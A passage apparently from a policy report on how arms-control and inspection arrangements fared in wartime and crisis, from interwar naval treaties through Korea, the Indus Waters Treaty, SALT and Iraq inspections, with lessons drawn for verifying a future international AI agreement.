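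The consultation was therefore close to a formality. Neither American telegram proposed keeping any part of the treaty, such as the exchange of building plans between friendly countries. Within a month, a clause written for countries at war had released a neutral country from the treaty.

The obligations never resumed, because the treaty expired on 31 December 1942, while the war was still going on. When an agreement has a fixed end date, a suspension may become permanent.

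Germany was not a member of the 1936 treaty. It had accepted separate limits in agreements with Britain, and Hitler renounced the main one in April 1939. By September, the treaty would have restricted Britain but not its enemy, so Britain's decision to suspend its obligations is easy to understand. The American decision is more worrying for an AI agreement with many members, because one country's war could release all the others from their obligations.

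### Gas and submarines

Rules about how to fight cannot sensibly include a clause that suspends them in war. Two agreements of this kind, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the submarine rules of 1936, had no inspectors. The Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries make and store it. Many members, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The submarine rules, which Germany accepted in November 1936, normally barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were in a place of safety.

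| Case | Could the victim reply in kind? | Military value of a violation | Would others notice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between the main European powers | Yes | Doubtful against troops with masks | Yes | Largely held |
| Italian gas in Ethiopia, 1935-36 | No | High against unprotected troops | Yes | Failed |
| Japanese gas in China, from 1937 | Barely | High in some battles | Usually | Failed |
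| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Yes, but at unequal cost | Very high | Usually | Collapsed |

Fear of retaliation explains the gas cases well. Italy used gas against Ethiopia although both had joined the Protocol, and Ethiopia had no gas and no bombers that could reach Italy. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas against China, which had little ability to retaliate, but not against the Americans. In Europe both sides held large stocks and could bomb each other's cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. The Nazi state showed no such restraint toward people who could not retaliate, and it murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, with gas in its killing centres.

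Fear of retaliation only partly explains why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on its beaches, although Germany could have answered in kind. In July 1944 Churchill asked his planners to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because they expected retaliation and partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive.

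Military usefulness better explains the submarine war. A submarine depends on surprise, is easy to sink on the surface and has no room for another ship's crew. Following the rules would have deprived Germany of most of the value of its submarines against Britain, which depended on imports. Britain also armed its merchant ships and told them to radio the position of any submarine they saw, which made stopping and searching them more dangerous. Retaliation was a weak threat because Germany had few merchant ships on the open ocean to lose. Germany relaxed its orders in stages from the autumn of 1939, and by August 1940 its submarines were attacking without warning in a wide zone around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

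The visibility of violations does little to distinguish the rule that held from those that failed. Foreign doctors and journalists reported Italy's gas attacks, but in July 1936 the League of Nations lifted the sanctions it had already imposed over the invasion. A sunken ship was obvious too, although the attacker could deny responsibility. A German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* on the first day of the war with Britain. American naval attachés interviewed the survivors and concluded that a submarine had sunk the ship (*USN Chron 1939*), while Germany denied any part in it. Visibility matters when the victim can retaliate, because retaliation depends on knowing what happened. A threat to retaliate in kind would therefore do less to prevent a secret AI training run.

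Another explanation, from the political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), is that armed forces kept to the rules that suited their established ways of fighting. German naval officers had built their plans around attacking merchant ships, whereas most armies regarded gas as a nuisance. This explanation fits Germany better than the United States, whose navy had trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships but attacked merchant ships as soon as the country entered the war.

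The submarine rules had limited force after the war. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz, the former commander of the German submarines, had broken the rules. It did not count those breaches in his sentence, because Britain had ordered its forces to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, and the Americans had fought the same kind of submarine war in the Pacific.

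## Agreements between enemies after 1953: Korea, South Asia and the superpowers

The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice, not a peace treaty. The military commanders of the US-led United Nations Command and of the North Korean and Chinese armies signed it, but South Korea refused. Each side feared that the other would use the pause to prepare a new offensive, so the armistice froze the forces in Korea at their existing strength and sent foreign officers to both halves of the country to check compliance. Germany had been inspected as a defeated country, but neither side in Korea had lost, and each had a say in who inspected it and where.

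### The neutral commission in Korea

The armistice let each side bring in soldiers only as one-for-one replacements, up to 35,000 a month, and weapons only to replace lost or worn-out ones of the same type and effectiveness. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check compliance. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the Communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Any country that had sent no combat troops to the war counted as neutral.

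The commission had twenty inspection teams, each with four officers, two from each pair of countries. Five teams in the North and five in the South worked at ports of entry, which were the harbours, airfields and railway stations through which troops and weapons were supposed to pass. The other ten waited at Panmunjom, in the demilitarised zone, to investigate reports of violations elsewhere. No team had the right to examine a weapon's secret features.

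The UN Command wanted inspectors to be free to go anywhere in Korea. The Communist side refused, and in the end each side chose its own five ports. *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson, 2009) recounts that more than 99% of the land border and coastline lay outside the inspectors' reach. So did Pyongyang airport and Nampo, the North's main port.

The teams in the North could do little even at the ports they were allowed to watch. They had to announce railway checks up to two hours ahead, and they often found the station empty. They could not see original shipping documents. At Manpo, trains from China ran through a looping tunnel before they reached the team's station, so workers could have unloaded them on the way. Near Sinuiju, according to a 1955 press report that Jonsson cites, the North built a branch line that bypassed the checkpoint.

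In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to inspect Uiju airfield, near the Chinese border, because it had intelligence that the North had brought in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Swedish and Swiss officers saw camouflaged jets. Their hosts told them the aircraft were military secrets and refused to show the logs that would have dated their arrival. The Polish and Czechoslovak officers argued that the complaint concerned only crates. After almost two weeks the team left, and the commission could not agree on a report.

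The commission could not send a mobile team out from Panmunjom without a majority, and it often split two against two. Between late November 1953 and mid-February 1954, the Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked six UN Command requests for inspections in the North. Paul Mohn, a Swedish general on the commission, asked whether a side had to admit a violation before a team could look for it.

Inspections in the South went better at first. The teams saw large troop rotations and checked samples of the cargo at Pusan, although the UN Command was careless about its reports. In April 1954 the UN Command imposed restrictions similar to the North's, and the teams on both sides then depended on what their hosts chose to show them. The UN Command also declared far more movements than the Communist side. In the first year of the armistice, it reported about 287,000 arrivals of personnel, and the Communist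 side reported about 13,000. By the end of May 1955 it had reported 16,141 movements of combat aircraft, and the Communist side none.

### How Korea lost its inspectors and its arms limit

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the commission's inspection rights in the South, citing Northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak officers. The North replied that the armistice could be changed only by mutual agreement and that the UN Command had itself obstructed the teams. In early June the commission's four members unanimously proposed a provisional withdrawal, which Sweden had suggested in March, and by 12 June every team was back at Panmunjom. The North insisted that the commission kept the right to send the teams out again, but the commission has not done so in the seventy years since.

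The North tried to use that right within months. In November 1956 its aircraft shot down one of two South Korean fighters that had crossed the front line, and the North asked for a mobile team to find out whether the plane had been armed. This time Sweden and Switzerland voted against sending a team.

The limit on new weapons lasted a year longer than the inspections. On 21 June 1957 the UN Command announced that it would stop observing the limit until there was a military balance and the North had shown by its actions that it would comply. In January 1958 the press reported that American nuclear weapons had arrived in South Korea, and in February the army paraded nuclear-capable artillery and Honest John rockets near Seoul. Matador cruise missiles followed in December. The North accused the United States of turning South Korea into a base for nuclear war. The UN Command answered that the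 North had smuggled in jets and other modern weapons by avoiding the ports of entry, and that it could keep up only by modernising its own forces.

Both accusations had some basis. The camouflaged jets at Uiju and the empty aircraft declarations make it hard to believe the North complied. But the UN Command's commander had proposed scrapping the weapons limit as early as January 1955, and Jonsson reports that American officials had trouble proving the North's violations well enough to justify that step. Obstructing the inspectors therefore damaged the North too, because it left the commission unable to confirm cheating or rule it out.

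In 1958 China withdrew its remaining troops from Korea, around 200,000 by the time it finished in October. The Communist side invited the commission to supervise, but the Swedish and Swiss members declined. The commission's weekly meetings shrank to between two and four minutes, though Swedish and Swiss officers still serve at Panmunjom. The arms limit depended on the inspections, but the ceasefire has held despite many armed clashes, which suggests that it never depended much on them.

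An AI inspectorate with half its members from each rival camp could deadlock in the same way if every visit needed a majority vote. Korea also shows that inspections can fail without a return to war. The armistice set no penalty for obstruction, so the UN Command could respond only by ceasing to comply as well.

### A treaty about rivers

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the use of three eastern rivers and gave Pakistan most of the water of three western rivers, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab. The western rivers flow through Indian-held territory before they reach Pakistan, and India may build hydroelectric plants on them if the designs stay within set limits. Pakistan therefore needs to know what India is building and how much water it is releasing.

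The treaty gave this job to two commissioners, one from each country. They exchange river data every month, meet at least once a year and make a general tour of the rivers every five years. Either commissioner can also ask for a prompt tour of a particular site, which is close to a challenge inspection.

India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, 1971 and 1999, and neither renounced the treaty. But the wars were a fairly easy test of the tours. Full-scale fighting lasted about seventeen days in 1965 and thirteen in 1971, and the 1999 conflict lasted less than three months. A government that owes its enemy one general tour every five years can usually get through a short war without having to decide whether to admit enemy engineers.

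Disputes over the treaty grew in peacetime. SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty* notes that none arose or escalated in the first 45 years, but that India and Pakistan have argued constantly over the past two decades, mostly about Indian hydroelectric plants. The commissioners last met in May 2022, and India began asking to renegotiate the treaty in 2023.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. "Abeyance" is not an established term in treaty law, but in practice India was claiming a right to suspend. The two countries' four days of fighting began only on 7 May, so combat did not cause the suspension. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan,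 told Krishnan (2026, *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*) that abeyance gave India one more way to influence Pakistan's conduct.

India no longer considers itself bound to share data or hold meetings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why India has rejected the Hague court Indus Waters Treaty ruling*. Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Pakistan's commissioner had written to his Indian counterpart four times about changes in the flow of the Chenab.

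### The rulings and the treaty's status now

A court of arbitration in The Hague was already hearing a Pakistani complaint about the design of Indian plants. India regards the court as illegally constituted and takes no part. In June 2025 the court held that India's announcement had not ended its authority to hear the case, and India's foreign ministry replied that India was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" (Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension*). The court issued an award on the treaty's design rules in August 2025 and another on how much water the plants may store in May 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

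The court ruled on the suspension itself on 31 August 2026. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reported that the judges unanimously found that India's announcement had no legal effect and that the treaty remained fully in force. They rejected arguments based on sovereignty, Pakistan's alleged sponsorship of terrorism and changed circumstances. They also found that India and Pakistan were not in an armed conflict at the time, and that a treaty of this type would keep operating even during one.

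The court also ordered India to stop pouring concrete above a set level in key parts of its Ratle plant on the Chenab. The order runs until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the plant's design, which is expected in July 2027. India must report any change to its building schedule, because it had stopped sharing updates.

India rejected the award. On 20 November 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in its position (The New Indian Express, *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged*, 2026). It is unclear whether any outside visits continue. Asianet Newsable describes India as taking part in the neutral expert's proceedings and site visits, but ThePrint reports that India also objected to the appointment of a neutral expert.

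Geography gives Pakistan some protection. Analysts told Krishnan that India could not quickly shut off the western rivers, because the dams and canals it would need do not exist and would take years or decades to build. In the terms used for AI, India's breakout time is long. Satellites would show a large dam under construction well before it could hold back a river, so Pakistan can tolerate a long inspection gap when it comes to the biggest threat. It is more exposed to sudden releases from existing dams, which would appear in the monthly data only afterwards.

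### A list of places not to bomb

India and Pakistan have kept up a much smaller exchange. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to give each other a list of those installations, with coordinates, every 1 January. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Neither government publishes its list.

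On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) describes it as the 35th consecutive exchange. The exchanges began in 1992 and went ahead in January 2000, six months after the 1999 war, and in January 2002, when the two countries had massed hundreds of thousands of soldiers on their border. The January date has never fallen during open fighting, so nobody knows whether either government would hand over its list during a war.

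A list of nuclear sites is also a list of targets, but this exchange probably tells an attacker little about large reactors, which are easy to find from the air. Listing a site that the other country has not found would reveal more, though no inspector checks whether either list is complete. The promise not to attack also seems to have held in May 2025, although India's air force had to deny rumours that it had struck Kirana Hills, which is linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

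### Arms control by satellite

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons while American forces were fighting North Vietnam, a Soviet ally that relied on Soviet weapons. North Vietnam launched a major offensive in March 1972. In April American bombs damaged Soviet merchant ships in the port of Haiphong, and on 8 May President Nixon announced that the US Navy was mining the harbour. The Soviet leadership could easily have cancelled a summit with Nixon planned for two weeks later, but still went ahead with it. On 26 May Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Moscow and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

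Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country would check the other by national technical means, chiefly photographic satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide what the other needed to see.

The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. Satellite photographs can be used to count missile silos and submarines under construction, but not spare missiles in a warehouse, so the interim agreement limited launchers. Photographs also cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The second agreement, SALT II (from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying several independently aimed warheads if either country had tested that type with them.

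The ban on concealment affected American building work at missile silos. Crews put shelters over the silos during the work, and the Soviet Union complained that its satellites could not see underneath. It raised the matter in a standing commission the two governments had set up for such disputes, and in 1977 the United States changed its use of the shelters.

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on ratification. The Senate never voted. Both governments still said they would keep to the treaty as long as the other did. They largely kept to its main limits until 1986, even though the United States was arming the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. President Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle an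 older missile submarine because a new one would otherwise have taken the United States over a limit.

This restraint was partial. The Soviet Union never gave up the roughly 250 launchers and bombers that ratification would have required it to eliminate. Reagan also accused it of deploying a forbidden new missile and of encrypting data from missile tests, which made the tests harder to monitor. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits, and that November it exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it.

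No war between the United States and the Soviet Union ever tested their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellites can monitor a country without its consent, but only if it does not attack them. In a war, each side would have had a strong reason to blind the other's satellites, because the cameras used to count silos can also be used to find targets.

### Why some arrangements lasted

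| Arrangement | What the host had to allow | Fighting between the parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean inspection teams | Foreign officers at its ports, railways and airfields | Stopped by the armistice, apart from clashes | Obstructed from 1953, withdrawn in 1956 |
| Indus data and tours | Enemy engineers at dams | Short wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999 | Survived the wars; India suspended the treaty in 2025 |
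| India-Pakistan site lists | Nothing beyond handing over the list | Short wars in 1999 and 2025 | Continues |
| SALT limits | Satellites overhead and no deliberate concealment | None; each armed the other's enemies | Largely observed until 1986 |

Whether the parties were at war with each other does not explain these results well. The Korean inspection teams failed during a ceasefire, while India and Pakistan kept exchanging their site lists through two rounds of fighting. Inspections under New START stopped although the United States and Russia were not at war with each other. Direct war may still matter more than these cases suggest, since none of them includes a long war between the parties.

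Less intrusive arrangements do better. The site lists and the satellites did not require anyone to enter the other side's territory, and both lasted. Indian and Pakistani engineers did visit each other's works for decades on the Indus tours, but a dam reveals much less about an army than a military port does, so Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off was mild there.

The balance of benefits explains India's decision to give up the Indus exchanges in 2025 better than intrusiveness does, because the exchanges were no more intrusive than before. India lies upstream, so it keeps its share of the water whether or not the treaty operates, while Pakistan depends on Indian data and restraint. By suspending the treaty, India could hurt Pakistan with little immediate harm to itself. Neither country would gain in the same way by ending the site lists, because each would lose the other's promise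 not to attack its reactors. The SALT limits also restrained both sides, and they ended when Reagan decided that the United States was getting too little in return.

An AI agreement could copy the site lists by having its members declare their large data centres every year and promise not to attack them. The declarations might well continue through a crisis. But governments have more reason to bomb a data centre than a reactor, because a data centre may be doing military work and destroying it releases no radiation. The SALT method would be harder to copy. Satellites could check a limit on the number of large data centres, roughly as they once counted silos. But a silo holds one missile at a time, whereas a data centre's owner can install faster chips without changing the building.

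## Iraq and Yugoslavia, 1991-2003: inspectors withdrawn before air strikes

Iraq accepted weapons inspectors in April 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Like Germany after 1918, it had no say in who inspected it. The inspectors worked there until December 1998, when they left hours before American and British forces began bombing the country. They did not return for almost four years. During that time, Iraq built missiles that the inspectors had earlier blocked, and the United States and Britain became wrongly convinced that it also had chemical and biological weapons.

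### What the inspectors could do, and what they destroyed

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and gave Iraq fifteen days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. The embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done what the resolution required.

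The inspectors could visit any site in Iraq without notice, declared or not. They could copy documents, interview staff, take photographs from the air and send samples abroad for analysis, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), the official history by UNSCOM's successor. They also left cameras running at factories that could have made weapons.

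By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it (UNSCOM 1998). The Project on Defense Alternatives also lists 16 destroyed buildings that had served the nuclear weapons programme.

Inspectors also found things that bombers had missed. Iraq had built its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in the desert in 1988 without foreign contractors. The coalition did not know the plant's purpose and did not bomb it in 1991, though it did bomb a baby milk factory that had come under suspicion. UNSCOM collected enough evidence to make Iraq admit in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme, and later had the plant demolished.

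Iraq lied at first. It declared 48 operational missiles in 1991 but kept another 85, and it declared no biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had kept some banned weapons but secretly destroyed them the previous summer. This turned out to be largely true, but no inspector had watched and Iraq had few records it was willing to show, so UNSCOM could not confirm how much was gone. Iraq lost more credibility in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the head of its weapons industries, defected. It then handed over a large archive that it had hidden on a chicken farm.

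### The break in 1998

Iraq had begun restricting the inspectors well before the bombing. In November 1997 it ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave, and UNSCOM temporarily withdrew most of the others, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. In January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, an American it called a spy. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad in February and negotiated special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites.

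That agreement lasted less than six months. On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation until the embargo ended and the UN reorganised UNSCOM, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. On 31 October it stopped all cooperation, including with the routine monitoring of factories. The same day, President Clinton signed a law that made removing Saddam Hussein's government an aim of American policy, which gave Iraq reason to doubt that cooperation would end the embargo. Four days later UNSCOM told the Security Council that it could no longer give any assurance that Iraq was complying.

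The United States and Britain ordered an attack in mid-November but called it off when Iraq reversed both decisions, according to *Disarmament Diplomacy's* account that month. The inspectors went back to work. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept its promise of full cooperation. He and the IAEA then evacuated their staff, and the bombing began on 16 December. CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018) reports that American and British forces dropped some 600 bombs and launched more than 425 cruise missiles in four days, and that the Security Council learned of the attack only after it had started.

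In December 1998, the UN withdrew its inspectors from Iraq for their safety before an attack meant to punish Iraq for obstructing them. Iraq responded by refusing to let them return, which ended the inspections. Politicians often said later that Iraq had expelled the inspectors, but this is not quite right.

In one small exception to the withdrawal, the IAEA sent a team once a year from January 2000 to check a declared stock of uranium under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement. The IAEA had no right to search for a weapons programme on these visits, which may be why Iraq allowed them.

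### Spying through the inspections

UNSCOM could not have worked without help from national governments, including their intelligence services. Governments supplied surveillance aircraft, laboratories and tips about where to look. In 1998 they also provided and paid more than 40 of the roughly 60 staff at its headquarters. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show that these staff answered only to UNSCOM.

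From the mid-1990s UNSCOM also listened to the radio traffic of the Iraqi guards who moved documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors. It had a legitimate reason to listen, but it needed American and other intelligence agencies to interpret the recordings, and the same guards protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999 the United States admitted that inspectors had installed surveillance equipment. In March the *Washington Post* reported a separate operation, unknown to UNSCOM. Over three years, American intelligence officers had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications.

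The targets of the December bombing included headquarters and barracks of the security services that UNSCOM had been investigating. Nobody has shown publicly how many of these targets were identified using information from inspections, and the United States had other sources. But Iraq had good reason to suspect a connection, which makes this an unusually clear example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

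It is harder to say how much the spying reduced Iraq's cooperation. Saddam Hussein restricted access because he believed some American inspectors were spies, according to EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes*. UNMOVIC lists the fear of foreign intelligence as one of seven likely motives for hiding information and does not claim to know which mattered most. Iraq also wanted to save valuable equipment, protect its suppliers and keep some missile work going. It had lied about its weapons from the first weeks, long before the eavesdropping started. The spying probably did more to keep the inspectors from returning than to cause the original obstruction, because once it was disclosed, Iraq could refuse UNSCOM and find sympathy on the Security Council.

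The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, with France, Russia and China abstaining. The new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had rules designed to prevent a repetition:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | Almost all employed by the UN |
| Intelligence | Contacts in both directions | Governments could give information but receive none |
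| Equipment | Mainly supplied by governments | Mainly bought by the inspectorate |
| Samples | Sometimes analysed by one national laboratory, with no share for Iraq | At least two laboratories, with a share for Iraq |

An AI inspectorate would have reason to copy these rules, especially the one on equipment, because a sensor on a data centre's network would be a good place to hide a listening device. Despite the better rules, however, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It agreed in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

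### What Iraq did during the gap

According to the Arms Control Association, a panel set up by the Security Council concluded in 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone. The panel also warned that Iraq was more likely to rebuild them without inspectors present, and that the inspectors' existing records would go out of date.

The warning proved correct for missiles. UNSCOM had worried that Iraq could extend a missile's range beyond the legal limit by adding fuel or fitting a lighter warhead, so it had set limits that inspectors could check with a tape measure or by looking at parts. A missile under development could be no more than 600 millimetres wide, and from 1997 Iraq could not reuse parts of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but it kept to them until the inspectors left.

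Iraq then broke both rules. In 2001 it began developing the Al Samoud-2, which was 760 millimetres wide and had an SA-2 engine, and it declared that it had made 97. Some flew slightly further than 150 kilometres. It had also started work on another missile, the Al Fatah, in 1999, within months of the inspectors' departure. These violations were real but modest, since neither missile could fly much beyond the 150-kilometre limit and the 37 Al Fatahs the army received had no guidance system.

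### UNMOVIC's four months

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, and by the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC had more than 200 people in Iraq. It decided that Al Samoud-2 missiles were illegal and supervised the destruction of 72 of them. It also found a litre or less of a chemical used to make mustard gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

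The inspectors also began to settle old questions. Iraq had long claimed that in 1991 it destroyed and buried 157 bombs made to carry biological agents. UNSCOM had dug up 24 of them, which left 133 in doubt throughout the gap in inspections. In early 2003 Iraqi workers dug up another 104 while UNMOVIC watched, leaving 29 in doubt. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

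UNMOVIC had about 100 unresolved issues on its list when all the inspectors left Iraq on 18 March because an American-led invasion was imminent. According to Boese's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*, UNMOVIC and the IAEA presented their plans for finishing the work to the Security Council the next day, hours before the invasion began.

### What governments believed and what was there

The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team with British and Australian members, searched Iraq after the invasion. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led it when it published its main findings in 2004. The middle column of the table gives the view of most American intelligence agencies in October 2002. The British government also judged, in its public dossier of September 2002, that Iraq had continued to make chemical and biological agents.

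| Programme | American estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | A stock of 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991 and did not resume production |
| Biological | Active, and mostly larger than before the Gulf War | No stocks or production; Iraq gave up the programme in the mid-1990s |
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding it | It ended in 1991, and Iraq made no organised effort to restart it |
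| Missiles | Some exceeded 150 km, and Iraq had a small hidden force of Scuds | Some exceeded 150 km, and Iraq had designs for longer ranges, but it had no Scuds |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) later made the same comparison and found that the main judgements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were wrong, but that the judgement about missile ranges was right. The Survey Group believed that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, so suspicions about his intentions were better founded than estimates of his stocks.

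Outside governments overestimated Iraq's arsenal partly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret in 1991. UNSCOM listed thousands of munitions that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed, and these governments came to treat them as weapons that Iraq still had. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that analysts also failed to allow for the decay of old chemical and biological agents, and may have assumed that production kept growing.

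Once the inspectors had gone, analysts had little new information to correct such assumptions. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and its WMD Commission later found that the intelligence agencies had collected too little useful information about Iraq's weapons. Analysts relied instead on Iraq's past behaviour. In a 2006 review that the National Security Archive obtained, the CIA admitted that its analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, and that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. A passage quoted by Time attributes the secret destruction to panic over inspections that were more intrusive than Iraq had expected. The missing weapons and records had looked to analysts as if Iraq was still hiding them.

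According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, Saddam Hussein also misjudged what the United States would do, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

The inspection gap removed the best means of finding out that the estimates were wrong, and four months of renewed inspections were too short to make up for it. But the gap was not the only cause of the overestimates. The CIA's review dates the error to the mid-1990s, when inspectors were still in Iraq, and the estimates became much more alarming in 2002, more than three years after the inspectors had left. Renewed access also did not change the decision to invade. American officials took UNMOVIC's failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

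The same could happen with AI chips. Suppose a country kept poor records and scrapped 50,000 old chips while inspectors were away. Its rival would have to decide whether the chips were in a landfill or a hidden data centre, and a cautious intelligence agency would probably assume the data centre. That error could lead the rival to break the agreement or to attack.

### Yugoslavia in 1999

Yugoslavia reacted differently to a much longer bombing campaign. Under the Florence Agreement of June 1996, Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and the two halves of Bosnia limited their tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties, which had all recently been at war, inspected one another's bases. By the spring of 1999 they had destroyed almost 6,600 weapons and carried out 338 inspections.

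NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 over its conduct in Kosovo. NATO was not a party to the sub-regional arms accord, so Yugoslavia was still at peace with the countries that inspected it. Boese's *Belgrade Suspends Implementation of Sub-Regional Arms Accord* reported that Yugoslavia suspended the accord anyway a week later, on the grounds that nobody could inspect its forces during air strikes, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. Yugoslavia probably also suspended it because showing tanks to inspectors would have made them harder to hide from the bombers.

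The agreement had no clause that allowed suspension. According to Jopp's *Regional Arms Control in Europe*, the other parties rejected the suspension but informally agreed to postpone inspections in Yugoslavia and hold only informal meetings until the fighting ended, so that Yugoslavia would not miss any decisions. They postponed seven inspections and carried out two among themselves in May. A separate agreement on military confidence-building inside Bosnia continued throughout.

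The bombing stopped in June after 78 days. Yugoslavia promised in July to resume, and in September it handed over new figures for its weapons and agreed to make up the postponed inspections by the end of the year. It would carry out four and receive five, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belgrade, KLA Move Forward on Arms Control, Disarmament*. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which helped to run the agreement, confirms the new schedule in its annual report, but the report came out before December and does not show whether the parties met it.

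NATO said it had hit 93 tanks and 153 armoured personnel carriers, but Yugoslavia reported almost no change in its numbers of either. Inspections could help to establish whether NATO had exaggerated, Yugoslavia had held more tanks than it was allowed before the war, or Yugoslavia was hiding its losses.

Yugoslavia suspended the agreement again in May 2000 because the United States had excluded it from a conference on Bosnia. Boese (2000), in *Belgrade Suspends Sub-Regional Arms Control Participation*, quotes an American official who had "no real concern" about the weapon limits. The agreement survived this suspension too, and the parties carried out their 600th inspection in September 2008.

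Yugoslavia was accepting inspections again within six months of the first suspension, despite eleven weeks of bombing. Iraq stayed closed to UN weapons inspectors for almost four years after four days of bombing, so the scale of the attack does not explain the difference. The Florence agreement let Yugoslavia inspect its neighbours, and Yugoslavia hoped that compliance would help it rejoin the OSCE, which had suspended its membership in 1992. Iraq had no such inspection rights, and by 1998 it had little hope that compliance would end the embargo. The Florence inspectors also came mainly to count tanks and guns at declared bases, whereas UNSCOM's had been investigating the security services that kept Saddam Hussein in power. Yugoslavia's partners also made it easy to resume inspections. They rejected the legality of the suspension but rescheduled the visits, and they did not ask for a new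 treaty or inspectorate first.

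## What the law allows when parties fight

No general treaty settles whether a state at war may suspend an agreement that does not provide for it, as Yugoslavia did in 1999. The closest thing to a rulebook is a set of 18 articles completed in 2011 by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly.

### How the law changed

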